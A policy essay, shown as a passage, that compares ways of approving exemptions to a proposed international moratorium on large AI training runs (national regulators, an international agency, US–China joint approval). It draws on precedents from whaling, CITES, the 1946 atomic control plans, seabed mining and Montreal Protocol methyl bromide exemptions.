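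Japan obeyed the order to revoke the JARPA II permits, and its fleet killed no whales in the Antarctic the following season. It then designed a new programme, NEWREP-A, with new objectives and a smaller catch. An expert panel of the whaling commission found in 2015 that Japan had not shown a need to kill whales for this research, but the government granted the permits anyway. In October 2015 Japan also stopped accepting the court's jurisdiction over disputes about living resources of the sea, so Australia could no longer bring the same kind of case.

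Japan announced in December 2018 that it would leave the whaling convention, and it left on 30 June 2019. It resumed commercial whaling the next day, but only in its own waters, which ended its Antarctic hunt. This was better for Antarctic whales than another decade of hunting under research permits. A member leaving an AI moratorium would probably have worse results, because a large training run within that country could endanger people everywhere.

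### What would carry over to a training run

The easiest part of CITES to copy is its rule that a permit needs a prior scientific finding, since that rule doesn't depend on anything crossing a border. An AI treaty could also create a central repository of findings, which CITES lacks, and require each national safety institute to file its findings there before the training run begins. If a finding was too secret to share in full, the treaty could require a summary and let a few cleared foreign experts read the original.

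The second permit is harder to copy because, under CITES, it relies on a shipment passing customs in another country. If the hospitals have their data, chips and staff all in one state, no foreign government has a permit to withhold. Whaling raised the same difficulty because Japanese ships caught whales on the high seas and landed them in Japan. CITES calls this "introduction from the sea" and requires a certificate, but the state that lands the catch issues it. In October 2018 the Standing Committee found that Japan had broken these rules by landing sei whales from the North Pacific for mainly commercial purposes, but other states could object only after Japan had approved the landings.

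Some training runs do cross a border. If the hospitals rented a data centre abroad, the treaty could require an exemption from both states, which would also stop applicants from choosing the more lenient one. States that export chips could require buyers, as a condition of sale, to use them only for lawful training runs, though these states would be consenting to the export and not to each training run. Countries could also bar their companies from using a foreign model unless its developer had a valid exemption. For a run that takes place wholly in one state, the treaty would have to appoint a second state to consent, which would be close to joint approval.

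Even where a border exists, a second state's consent protects other countries only if its interests differ from those of the first. Countries whose laboratories use Cambodia's macaques had little reason to support a suspension. In the same way, a neighbour that expected cheap access to the hospitals' model would be a poor check on the regulator that approved it.

A version of the Review of Significant Trade could also work for AI. Each state would report the size, purpose and conditions of every exempt training run, and a committee would look for unusual patterns, such as a regulator that had never refused a domestic applicant. If the regulator didn't improve, the other members could stop recognising its exemptions, close their data centres to its developers and refuse to buy the resulting models. This is milder than Belfield's proposal to cut off a country's chips, because it could apply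 to a single class of exemptions. But a ban on buying the models would put little pressure on a government that wanted them for its own army or hospitals. Japan's research whaling was also hard to influence through trade, because the whale meat was sold in Japan.

The review is also too slow for AI. Between the start of the seahorse listing and Vietnam's suspension, the hospitals could have used their 2,000 chips to complete more than 70 training runs of the size they requested. This kind of review could correct a regulator's habits over several years, but the treaty would need another way to stop a dangerous run before it finished.

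The court's test would work well for AI training because it lets outsiders examine an exemption without agreeing on how dangerous the model is. A court could ask the hospitals' government why diagnosis required 3 × 10^24 FLOP when the cap was 10^24, and whether the hospitals had first tried to adapt an existing model. If the developer later used far less computation than it had requested and still claimed success, the court could doubt the original request. The treaty would have to define the permitted purposes itself to meet Gogarty and Lawrence's objection. Otherwise the hospitals could say their aim was to build a general medical assistant, which would justify a model of almost any size.

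Australia's case took three years and ten months, and the hunt continued during that time, so a court for AI would also need the power to halt a training run while it considered a case. The treaty itself should give the court jurisdiction, so that a government could not withdraw from that jurisdiction after losing a case and remain a member. That would be a large concession for the two leading AI powers. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in the 1980s, and the People's Republic of China has never given one. They might more readily accept an arbitration panel that could rule only on exemptions.

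## The case for an international body that decides itself

CITES and the whaling convention leave the first decision to a government that may want its own traders or whalers to succeed. If an international body approved exemptions to the moratorium, officials who answer to all the treaty's members would make the first decision instead, though the hospitals would still train their model in their own country.

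### What a single authority could do better

Separate regulators will sometimes give different answers to identical requests because they accept different levels of risk. A single body would apply the same risk limit to every applicant. It might choose the limit badly, but a refused applicant would at least know that no competitor abroad had been held to a looser one.

A single body could also keep officials from ruling on applications from their own country's firms. Japan's government made such decisions itself when it issued whaling permits to an institute it subsidised. An international body could assign the hospitals' application to staff from other countries. Euro-area governments accepted something similar when they made the European Central Bank the direct supervisor of their largest banks.

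Good assessors are scarce. In 2025 David Luan, head of an Amazon laboratory working on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work), said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge budget to develop a frontier model. The estimate appears in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Twenty national regulators with ten such people each would need 200. Assessing a model is easier than building one, so the shortage is probably less severe than this suggests, but small states would still struggle to hire anyone qualified.

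Finally, a single authority would stop developers from shopping for approval. Suppose twenty regulators each have a 5 percent chance of wrongly approving a certain dangerous run. A developer who can apply to all of them has a 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent, chance of getting at least one approval. This exaggerates the danger, because regulators who read the same evidence would often make the same mistakes, and a treaty could make one refusal binding everywhere. But regulators would also have a motive to relax their standards, since the most permissive country would attract data centres and jobs.

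The drawback of a single body is that a flaw in its test for dangerous biological knowledge would affect every exemption in the world. The treaty could reduce this risk by letting the home state refuse a run that the body had approved. If each had a 5 percent chance of wrongly approving a dangerous run, and their errors were independent, only one dangerous run in 400 would pass both.

### The atomic plans of 1946

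The idea dates to early 1946, when a US State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal asked consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer how the world could control atomic energy. Their plan, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (reproduced by Atomic Archive), proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The Authority would control the world's uranium and thorium, run the plants that could make material for bombs, and do all research on atomic explosives.

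States and companies could do safer work under licence. A university that wanted a small research reactor would submit the design, and the Authority would approve it, suggest improvements and lease out the fuel through the university's government. The consultants believed the Authority could "denature" this fuel so that nobody could build a bomb with it. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) says this is technically impossible. The Authority would also keep revising which work counted as dangerous as science advanced, much as an AI agency would have to revise a FLOP cap.

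The Acheson-Lilienthal report argued against relying on inspection alone, because it is easier to spot an operation that should not exist at all than to tell whether a lawful one is breaking the rules. If only an international authority may mine uranium, any other mine is a violation, whatever its owner intends. Exemptions weaken this advantage for AI, because a large medical training run and a large forbidden one use the same chips and similar amounts of power. A single authority could recover part of the advantage by keeping one register of approved runs. Inspectors could then treat any large run missing from the register as a violation without having to determine its purpose.

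The consultants also doubted that an agency that only did inspections could recruit people who understood the technology. The Authority they proposed would do its own research, and its engineers would learn what was happening in national laboratories while helping the laboratories with their reactors. But they warned against concentrating too much in the Authority and wanted states to produce radioactive isotopes themselves.

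Bernard Baruch, the US representative on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented a tougher version on 14 June 1946. He told the delegates they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005). His plan left mining and refining to private industry and abolished the great powers' veto over the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs in stages as international control took effect. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead to keep the veto, destroy all atomic bombs within three months and let states set the penalties in their own laws.

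On 30 December the commission adopted a report that included Baruch's rule on the veto. The vote was ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, as the reporter Peter Kihss wrote in *1946*. But the plan could not work without the Soviet Union, and it had effectively failed by early 1947, according to the US Department of Energy's *International Control*.

ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* attributes the failure to countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty. That was part of the reason. The Soviet delegation also feared being outvoted, and complained that the agency would be "an international trust dominated by the United States", according to a parliamentary paper in the National Library of New Zealand.

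The order of the steps was as much of an obstacle. Baruch's plan began with a survey of Soviet resources, so the United States could have learned where the uranium was, then left the agreement and kept its bombs. Gromyko's plan required the United States to disarm before any controls existed. Stalin was in any case committed to building a bomb and did not want foreign inspectors, while many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that even much better diplomacy would probably not have prevented it.

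One failure between two hostile powers suggests that a state which is behind will not submit to a majority while its rival keeps the lead, though it doesn't prove that states will always reject an international licensing body. An AI moratorium should therefore bind the leading states from its first day. AI is harder to centralise than atomic technology in one respect. Governments controlled atomic technology in 1946, whereas private companies develop AI and sell it across the economy. An authority that took over all the dangerous work would have to close or absorb parts of existing businesses.

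### A fixed cap or a single laboratory

The simplest AI proposal, Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), has no exemptions to approve. The draft treaty would ban AI systems above 10^24 FLOP and require safeguards for those above 10^21. Members would negotiate in good faith to create an international agency, which would adjust both thresholds. The agency could lift the ban once it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely.

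The hospitals could not ask this agency for permission. They could train their model only if the agency raised the cap to 3 × 10^24 FLOP for everyone, which would also allow every other developer a run of that size. But Miotti expects the thresholds to fall over time, as better algorithms produce dangerous systems with less computation. A rule without exemptions prevents favouritism between applicants, but developers would lobby to raise the cap instead, and raising it under that pressure would do more damage than one mistaken exemption.

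Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) come closer to the atomic plan in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. Their consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to train models above a set limit, and they suggest 10^24 FLOP. Signatory states would require cloud companies to block larger runs by anyone else. The consortium would begin with models no more capable than existing ones, try to make them provably safe, and stop if it failed. *Taking control* (2023) promotes the same consortium as a form of democratic oversight, because world leaders and experts would decide when further development was safe.

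Hausenloy and colleagues say that narrow systems such as medical imaging would continue as before. But a strict FLOP limit would still apply to the hospitals' model, which is unusually large. The hospitals could hand the project to MAGIC, whose first products might well be medical, or they could apply to use the "compute bank" the paper mentions, which outside users could reach remotely. Either way, MAGIC would decide which projects could use its computers, and it might favor its own research over the hospitals' request.

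MAGIC would also pose a greater risk of a single point of failure than a licensing agency, because the world's most dangerous models would all be in one place. Hausenloy and colleagues propose heavy security and isolation from the internet. They concede that centralisation could slow safety research, and suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative, though it would be harder to secure. They leave aside whether governments would agree to any of this.

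### The ISIA and the governments behind it

The draft treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* does provide for exemptions. It would create an International Superintelligence Agency, or ISIA, with different powers over runs of different sizes. Article IV of the draft sets these rules:

| Size of the training run | What the developer's state must do | What the ISIA can do |
|---|---|---|
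| Below 10^22 FLOP | Nothing | Nothing in advance |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Report the run before it starts, with all the training code | Refuse it for lack of access to data, monitor it or pause it; 30 days without a reply count as approval |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibit the run | Allow it under an exemption that two-thirds of the Executive Council support |

The ISIA can extend the 30-day period any number of times, although a state may appeal against excessive delay. If monitoring reveals worrying abilities or behaviour, the agency can pause one training run or a class of runs until it considers them safe.

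Under Article III, governments control the agency through two bodies. Every member has one vote in the Conference, which elects ten of the fifteen members of the Executive Council. The other five seats belong permanently to the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France. The Council appoints the Director-General, who runs the agency, to a four-year term by a two-thirds vote, and can dismiss them by the same majority. It decides on proposed rule changes by a simple majority. In urgent cases the Director-General can change a threshold alone, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

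No state has a veto. If all fifteen Council members vote, an exemption needs ten votes, so even the five permanent members together would be one vote short of blocking it. The United States and China would each have one of the fifteen votes on whether their own companies could train. MIRI has since moved towards joint approval. Its 2026 paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, leaves authority with a council that would at first consist of those two countries.

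States have accepted majority votes before. International technical unions gave up unanimity in the nineteenth century because it was impractical and their powers were limited, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures*. The ISIA would have much broader powers. A state could withdraw after twelve months' notice, but it would first have to disable its large chip clusters or hand control of them to the agency, so a government that objected to a vote would find it very hard to leave.

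The agency could also come under the influence of the states it supervises. A Director-General who wanted a second term would need ten votes in the Council and might avoid offending large members. Members would fund the agency on a scale derived from that of the United Nations, where the United States and China together pay about two-fifths of the regular budget. Either could threaten to withhold its share of the agency's funding. Limiting the Director-General to a single term of six or seven years and giving the agency a financial reserve would make it harder to pressure, though governments would still bargain over the appointment.

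No outside court could overrule the ISIA. A state that disputed a refusal would complain to the Executive Council, which may itself have refused the request, and the hospitals could not complain at all. National constitutions may not allow this arrangement. A small appeals panel with judges from outside the Council would solve much of the problem for exemptions.

### The hospitals apply to the ISIA

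The hospitals' run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP exceeds the draft's limit for new models. If they started from an existing model, they would still use five times the draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training, so they need an exemption either way. The draft names medical technology as a possible ground for one, provided that the Director-General considers the activity safe.

The hospitals' government would probably submit the request, since the treaty deals with states. The agency's staff would examine the code and the data under supervision, and the Council would vote. The earlier assumptions allow one week to check the file and four to assess it. If the government took another week to forward the request and the Council took two to vote, the hospitals would have their answer on day 56 instead of day 42, a modest delay. But the 30-day deadline doesn't apply above the cap, and if the Council voted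 on exemptions only twice a year, the wait for a vote would average three months. The Council could avoid this by exempting a class of medical models once and leaving the staff to check each run.

Monitoring would be easy to start because the treaty would already require the agency to supervise the hospitals' data centre. This requirement covers any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, and the hospitals' 2,000 H200s have about 125 times that. The agency's staff could ask for copies of the model during training and stop the run if the copies showed abilities unrelated to medicine. Under national approval, the international body would see the file only after training had ended.

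The hospitals and their government would worry about keeping their secrets. The draft requires the agency to log access to data, prevent copying and keep information about declared runs confidential unless it finds a violation. These rules would do more to reassure the hospitals about patient records than to reassure a military developer. Copies of models are a greater danger, since an agency that collected them from every large project would be a target for intelligence services. Its staff could instead test the models on the developers' own secured servers and keep only the results.

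If the hospitals trained without permission, the ISIA would have to rely on governments to stop them. Under the draft, the other members would presume that an unauthorised run above the limits was an attempt to build superintelligence. They could respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, with sabotage or military force if necessary and proportionate. Most members would see that bombing a data centre over a diagnostic model was disproportionate, but the presumption still makes a wrongful refusal more serious, because a dispute over permission could become a reason for attack.

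The agency's other remedies depend on governments too. The commentary in *Article XI Dispute Resolution* suggests that the Executive Council could take its recommendations to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. The Security Council's permanent members, who have no veto in the ISIA, could then veto enforcement.

### Permission to explore the seabed

An international body already decides who may explore for minerals on the deep seabed. The International Seabed Authority, which began work in 1994 under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, controls mineral activities on the seabed beyond national jurisdiction. The convention treats this area as the common heritage of mankind. A company needs a member state to sponsor its application, and the sponsor must make sure the company follows the rules.

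The Authority's Legal and Technical Commission examines the application first. Governments nominate its members, the Authority's 36-state Council elects them for five years, and they may have no financial interest in seabed mining. The Commission then recommends that the Council approve or reject the plan.

The Council can hardly reject a plan that the commission recommends. To do so, it needs a two-thirds majority of the members voting and a majority in each of four groups of members. Three of these groups have only four members each, and one of the three consists of states that have invested heavily in seabed mining. If all 36 states vote, two of the investors can therefore save a plan that the other 34 want to stop. If the Council doesn't decide within the deadline, normally 60 days, the plan passes automatically. When the commission doesn't recommend a plan, the Council may still approve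 it under its ordinary voting rules.

By 2025 about 30 exploration contracts were in force with state agencies and private companies, and the Council appears never to have rejected a plan that the commission recommended. A similar record at a national AI regulator would justify an investigation. The Authority's record is partly defensible because exploration does much less damage than mining, and it has not yet approved any commercial mining. Training, however, creates the dangerous model itself, so an AI body should make approval harder to reach than rejection. The ISIA draft does this by requiring two-thirds of its Council to vote for an exemption.

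An international body can also get too close to the industry it regulates. In 2022 *The New York Times* reported that the International Seabed Authority had given data on valuable sites to executives of a company that hoped to mine them. The Authority defended this as proper. A single body can also be slow. In 2021 Nauru, which sponsors one of the Authority's contractors, invoked a clause that gave the Authority's Council two years to finish the rules for commercial mining. The Council missed the deadline and had still not adopted the rules by the end of 2025.

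The United States never joined the convention, even though other states revised the seabed rules in 1994 largely to meet its objections and guaranteed it a seat on the Council if it joined. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining in international waters under a 1980 American law. Days later The Metals Company, a Canadian firm whose subsidiaries hold exploration contracts from the Authority, applied for an American permit through its US subsidiary. The US government regards seabed mining as a freedom of the high seas that a treaty it never joined can't take away. Leticia Carvalho, the Authority's secretary-general, replied that no state may license mining there on its own. In July 2025 the Council asked its commission to examine whether contractors were breaking their obligations.

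The Authority has no ships to stop a mining vessel. Its members can refuse to recognise American permits, and it can act against contractors that break their agreements with it. These measures work only if a company needs the Authority or its members' markets. Older agencies have had trouble even with states that accepted their rules. Lawfare cites the difficulties international inspectors of nuclear and chemical programmes had in Iran, Syria and Russia.

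The seabed comparison makes international approval look easier than it would be for AI. Governments gave up little territory when they let the Authority license the deep seabed, because no state owns it, but an AI body would decide what happens inside a country's own data centres. An AI body could, however, enforce its decisions more strongly, because the ISIA draft requires members to refuse AI chips to countries outside the treaty. Like Belfield's plan to cut off chips, that threat would be weakest against the United States, because the other suppliers would have to side with the agency against their most important ally.

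## The case for joint approval by states

The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch plan partly because it expected the other members to outvote it. Joint approval addresses that fear by requiring several governments to consent to each exemption, and in some versions any one of them can block it. China and the United States could then block each other's training runs. Supporters believe the two rivals might join a moratorium on these terms but not on others.

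### What a veto is worth to a rival

Suppose American officials learn that a Chinese laboratory has an exemption for a very large training run. If a Chinese regulator granted it, they will wonder what the regulator overlooked. If an international council granted it against the American vote, they will have publicly called the run dangerous and failed to stop it. Either way, some of them will argue for leaving the agreement and training something larger. Their argument would be much weaker if the United States could have vetoed the exemption and chose not to.

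Suppose, for illustration, that a training run with military value benefits the country that trains the model by 1 unit and harms its rival by 3. If the United States and China each approve ten such runs for themselves, each gains 10 units and loses 30, so both would be better off with no exemptions. If each can veto the other's runs, none of these goes ahead. Suppose also that a medical model benefits its owner by 1 unit and harms the rival by only 0.1. If each country lets the other train one, both come out 0.9 units ahead.

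A government that can veto exemptions can ensure that they don't leave it worse off than a ban without exemptions would, provided it judges the requests correctly. In return, it has to let its rival veto the government's own requests. That is a good bargain for a state that fears its rival's progress more than it values its own exemptions.

The founders of the United Nations gave five powers a veto in the Security Council for a similar reason, and none of the five has left, though they have had other reasons to stay. The Security Council is notorious for deadlock, but deadlock over an exemption would do less damage because the ban would continue. MIRI argues that governments will find it harder to relax the limits in its draft agreement under short-term pressure if every change needs consensus, meaning that no participating state objects.

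### MIRI's council of two

MIRI published this draft in November 2025 and an abbreviated version, MIRI's *Summary*, in May 2026. Article I bans the development of superintelligence. Article II sets the same FLOP limits as the treaty draft that accompanied *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the biggest change from that earlier draft is in who makes the decisions.

Article III replaces the fifteen-state Executive Council with one that at first consists of the United States and China and acts only by consensus. The new Council appoints the Director-General of a Coalition Technical Body (CTB), whose staff would track chips, assess training runs and update the technical rules. Each Council member can veto any CTB decision, but both governments must agree to recall the Director-General. Only Council members fund the regular budget.

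Article IV, which covers training, still requires a state to report any run above 10^22 FLOP in advance. But now an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the data centre, must also approve the run in writing. Either inspector can refuse or demand changes. They also check that the developer uses only training techniques on a list that the CTB maintains, and they may not take any data away.

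The article keeps the ban on training above 10^24 FLOP but lets the CTB authorise "carveouts" for safe activities. MIRI gives safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology as examples. A carveout stands unless a Council member vetoes it.

The other articles let the two powers check on each other. Articles V to VII require large chip clusters to be kept in declared facilities, and provide for tracking new chips and monitoring how their owners use them. Articles VIII and IX restrict research that would advance general AI, but not research on medical diagnosis. Under Article X, the CTB must pass everything it learns to both governments, which also run their own verification. Article XIII lets the CTB test new models so that it can adjust the limits, and Article XIV lets the Council amend the agreement. Articles XI, XII and XV, on disputes, the use of force and withdrawal,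 largely follow the earlier draft.

### Two signatures for the smaller runs

| Training run | Consent it needs | If Washington or Beijing does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | None | It goes ahead |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Written approval from a US and a Chinese inspector | It can't start |
| Above 10^24 FLOP, under a carve-out | Authorisation by the CTB and no veto from a Council member | It goes ahead |

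Mid-sized runs therefore need approval from both governments, while larger ones can go ahead unless one of them objects. If a budget dispute in Washington kept the American inspectors at home, every mid-sized run in the world would stop, but the CTB could keep authorising the largest ones. A developer whose medical run of 9 × 10^23 FLOP was held up by one inspector might do better to enlarge it past the cap and apply for a carve-out.

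Under this arrangement, a government that missed its chance to object to a carve-out for "medical technology" could find that it had let through dozens of large models, because a carve-out can cover a whole class of runs. That risk remains even though the arrangement has a reasonable defence. A carve-out covers purposes that experts have already judged safe, whereas a mid-sized run could be for anything, including a test of a forbidden technique. The Director-General also needs both governments' support to get the job.

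The draft is also ambiguous. Its rule on inspectors applies to every run above 10^22 FLOP, with no exception for carve-outs. Read literally, the rule would require a large medical run to avoid a veto first and then get both signatures at the site. This would be slower, but it would rightly put the stricter test on the larger runs.

A more serious problem is that a Council member can also use its veto to protect a run. The CTB may pause a worrying run, but each member can veto any CTB decision, so the United States could apparently veto a pause in an American run or block the withdrawal of a carve-out that American companies were using. A challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspected site, also needs the consent of both powers, including the one that controls the site. Negotiators could fix much of this by letting members veto only permissions, so that either government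 could stop a run but would need the other's agreement to keep one going.

### The hospitals apply to two capitals

Suppose the hospitals are in Canada, which would not be on the Council. Their run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP needs an exemption, so the Canadian government sends the code, the data and the estimate to the CTB. On the earlier assumptions, forwarding, checking and assessing the request take six weeks in all. If the Director-General authorises the run on day 42 and the two powers have 30 days to object, the hospitals can start on day 72. They could start on day 42 under national approval and on day 56 under the fifteen-state council.

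The 30 days are an assumption, because MIRI's draft sets no deadline for a veto. Without a deadline, the hospitals could rent 2,000 chips, begin training and learn in the fourth week that China objects. They would also need to know whether the inspectors must sign, and whether all their techniques are on the approved list. Each Council member can also veto additions to that list, so a hospital team with an unusual training method might face two political decisions.

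If one power refuses, Canada can take the dispute to the Council, where the state that refused has to agree to any remedy. The hospitals could instead cut the run to 10^24 FLOP, a third of the computation, but they would then need both signatures for the smaller model.

An American consortium would be better placed because its government would sit on the Council. China could still veto the run, but might let it pass if it wanted approval for a medical run of its own. Canada has no veto to trade. It could offer something else, such as minerals or support in another negotiation, but its hospitals would then depend on bargains unrelated to medicine.

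### Strawberries and the ozone layer

States have already decided jointly on exemptions from a ban. Methyl bromide, a gas that farmers inject into soil to kill pests before planting strawberries, tomatoes and other crops, damages the ozone layer. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the layer, developed countries agreed to stop producing and importing the gas by 2005, except for uses that the parties jointly accepted as critical. Unlike Japan with its whaling permits, no government could grant itself this exemption.

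According to the American appeals judge Randolph (2006), in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency*, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) invited applications from users in May 2002, long before the ban. Its biologists and economists chose which applications to support, and in February 2003 the United States asked for about 10,000 tonnes for sixteen uses. Two international expert groups reviewed each country's request. The parties deadlocked in November 2003 and called the treaty's first extraordinary meeting for the following March.

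At that meeting the United States wanted exemptions that lasted several years, and the European Community wanted the amounts to fall every year. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–26 March 2004* (2004) describes the compromise, a "double cap" with one limit on how much a country could use and a lower one on how much it could newly produce or import. The United States received 8,942 tonnes of critical uses, of which 7,659 could be new and the remaining 1,283 would come from stocks. The exemption lasted only one year, and the parties put off the American proposal for longer ones.

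Because the other parties could refuse the American request, they in effect kept American production from rising again. CBS News reported that the American delegation had sought to raise production by nearly 30 percent. The parties agreed to 7,659 tonnes, about 30 percent of American consumption in 1991. According to the campaign group PANNA, earlier cuts had already brought use down to that level.

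The parties were less successful in limiting use. In August 2005 the EPA authorised the use of about 611 more tonnes from stocks (EPA, *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone*, 2005), raising the American total for the year to about 9,553 tonnes, roughly 95 percent of the original request. The parties had also told governments to take existing stocks into account before permitting new production, but the EPA still allowed the full 7,659 tonnes, and an American court declined to enforce the parties' conditions.

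### The exemptions after 2005

In March 2004 the parties allowed eleven countries to produce or import a total of 12,153 tonnes, 63 percent of it for the United States. Including stocks and later additions, critical uses for 2005 totalled about 16,000 tonnes. The next round was difficult too. UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XVI/2* approved part of the requests for 2006 provisionally, until a second extraordinary meeting in July 2005.

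After that the amounts fell steadily. Developed countries received exemptions for about 5,300 tonnes in 2009, a third of the 2005 figure. The American share rose to about 80 percent because most other countries gave up the pesticide sooner. The United States received an exemption for about 235 tonnes in 2016 and requested none for later years. A few other countries, including some developing countries whose ban began in 2015, still received small exemptions into the 2020s.

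The fall was partly due to better substitutes, but the rules helped. A country that wanted an exemption after 2005 had to submit a plan for ending its critical uses and report on its progress, and the experts reviewed its requests every year. Each exemption expired, so a deadlock over renewal would have ended it. MIRI's carve-outs have no expiry date, so a government could keep one in place just by vetoing its withdrawal. That would no longer work if carve-outs lapsed after a year.

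The analogy has limits. Negotiators can compromise on tonnes of methyl bromide or on FLOP, but a training run cut by a third may produce a model that nobody wants. Another tonne of methyl bromide also does a small, roughly predictable amount of damage, whereas one bad exemption for AI could be catastrophic. Most importantly, the United States and Europe did not regard each other's methyl bromide exemptions as a military threat. The precedent shows that many states can jointly ration exemptions to a ban and eventually reduce them, but not that a veto would keep two hostile powers in an agreement. The arms control treaties MIRI cites are better evidence about inspections than about exemptions.

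### Delay, favours and hostages

Thirteen months passed between the American request and the agreement. In that time, the hospitals' 2,000 chips could complete nine training runs of the planned size. The delay would matter more to AI developers than to farmers, who can apply years ahead. MIRI cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after thirteen months the hospitals would need only about 0.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train the same model and would no longer need an exemption from the cap. However, the hospitals could not count on this, because the draft's research restrictions are meant to slow the trend.

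A council of two states should decide faster than the parties to the Montreal Protocol, who numbered 186 in 2004. Much of the delay under the Protocol came from settling general rules, and after the 2006 round the parties could usually decide at their regular annual meetings. An AI agreement could avoid some of this delay by settling its criteria before the first application. It would still need a deadline for objections, because without one, a government that dislikes a request but doesn't want to refuse it openly could simply wait.

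Vote-trading is harder to prevent. In 2004 several of the governments judging requests for methyl bromide exemptions had submitted their own, which gave them a reason to be lenient. Britain held that the chemical "should not be phased back in by excessive critical uses" (Hansard, 2004), but it had applied too and received 128 tonnes of new production. Spain asked for more than the experts had recommended. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that the parties approved the addition even though the experts said they could make no further recommendation. The experts had sometimes given a country the "benefit of the doubt" when they could not verify its claims.

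Governments also discussed other issues at the meeting. Argentina pressed for leeway for developing countries that were cutting their use ahead of schedule, according to IPS. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision Ex.I/1* shows that the same meeting postponed a decision on those countries' next cuts. A government could easily have traded one issue for another, though this doesn't prove that any did.

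If the United States and China each let the other train a safe medical model, both benefit and nobody else suffers. But they could also trade exemptions for dangerous runs. Suppose such a run benefits its owner by 5 units, harms the rival by 3 and harms all other countries by a total of 10. If each power lets the other have one, each gains 2 overall and the rest of the world loses 20. A veto protects the states that hold it from each other, but it doesn't protect other countries when those states agree.

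The opposite problem is hostage-taking, in which a government refuses a harmless request to gain something unrelated. China could delay an American medical model until the United States allowed more chip sales, and the United States could delay a Chinese one over tariffs. The treaty could require any state that refuses a request to give written reasons that concern the training run itself, and the CTB could publish its finding alongside them. A determined government would invent a safety concern, but would at least have to defend it against the experts' report.

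Fear of retaliation would discourage states from blocking each other's requests without good reason, provided that both want exemptions. A state with ten requests pending will hesitate to block its rival's, but a state with none can refuse freely. Joint approval is therefore most stable when the two powers have similar needs. A country that fell far behind in AI, or lost interest in it, would be more likely to block its rival's requests.

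### Everyone outside the council

MIRI argues that its Council should be small because the United States and China lead in AI and must both take part, and because fewer decision-makers can act more flexibly. MIRI expects other powerful states to seek seats. But each new member would gain a veto, and both existing members would have to agree to admit it. They have little reason to agree unless the newcomer controls something they need, such as the machines that make advanced chips.

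Other countries would have almost no formal influence over exemptions. The Council may invite them to its discussions, and they may recommend amendments that it is free to ignore. If the Council amends the agreement, the change binds them without their consent. A country that objects can leave only by giving up its large chip clusters. Developing countries made a similar complaint about the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, and they would have good reason to complain again if the two powers approved each other's medical models and refused everyone else's.

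Every party to the Montreal Protocol had a seat at its meetings, and 114 governments sent delegates in March 2004. Brazil objected that such large exemption requests undermined developing countries' own efforts, and India expressed concern about the total. They did not stop the exemptions, but the large applicants had to answer them in public and apply again the next year. An AI agreement could copy this without giving every state a veto. For example, the two powers could each keep a veto, and a third of the other members acting together could also block an exemption above the cap. That would make it much harder for the two powers to trade approvals for dangerous training runs, although a well-organised group of other members could then block exemptions to extract concessions.

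## Do national regulators favour domestic firms?

Supporters of joint and international approval accept slower decisions largely because they expect a national regulator to be lenient towards its own country's developers, as Japan's government was towards its whalers. No state has ever granted an AI exemption, so nobody can test this expectation directly. But official inquiries have examined how the US aviation regulator treated Boeing, and economists have measured how bank supervisors treat local banks.

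### A regulator that counts only its own country

A regulator can favour domestic developers without being corrupt or careless. Its parliament created it to serve one country, so it may count all the benefits a training run brings to that country but only the harm that would fall there.

Let B be the run's benefit to the world, and let H be the expected harm, which is the probability of a disaster multiplied by the damage. The regulator's country keeps a share b of the benefit and would suffer a share s of the harm. The regulator approves when

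b × B > s × H,

but the world as a whole gains only when B > H.

Suppose an AI company asks to train a model that would bring the world 100 units of benefit, 80 of them to the company's own country. The model has a 2 percent chance of causing 20,000 units of damage, so the expected harm is 400 units. If the country would suffer 5 percent of that harm, its regulator compares a benefit of 80 with a harm of 20 and approves the run, even though the world's expected net loss is 300 units.

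The regulator would still refuse the most dangerous runs, because the country's own 5 percent of the expected harm exceeds 80 once the total passes 1,600 units. Between 100 and 1,600, it would approve runs that the world should refuse. The upper limit would be 320 for a country that would suffer a quarter of the harm, and 16,000 for one that would suffer half a percent. Small states that attract large projects therefore have the worst incentives.

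If a foreign company proposed the same run in the same country and only 10 units of the benefit stayed there, the regulator would compare 10 with 20 and refuse. This is domestic bias, because the risk is the same.

The bias disappears when a country's share of the benefit equals its share of the harm. If the hospitals offered their medical model to patients everywhere on equal terms, their home state might receive 5 percent of the benefit and bear 5 percent of the risk. Its regulator would then make the same decision as one that weighed the benefits and risks to all countries. This model of regulators' decisions therefore predicts the most bias when a country keeps the gains to itself.

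*Supranational Supervision* (Haselmann, Singla and Vig, 2022) raises the same concern about local bank supervisors, who may ignore losses outside their jurisdiction. But regulators also have reasons to care about foreigners. Other states may retaliate or stop trusting their approvals, and many officials would be ashamed to approve something that endangered people abroad. Evidence is needed to show how much these reasons affect regulators' decisions.

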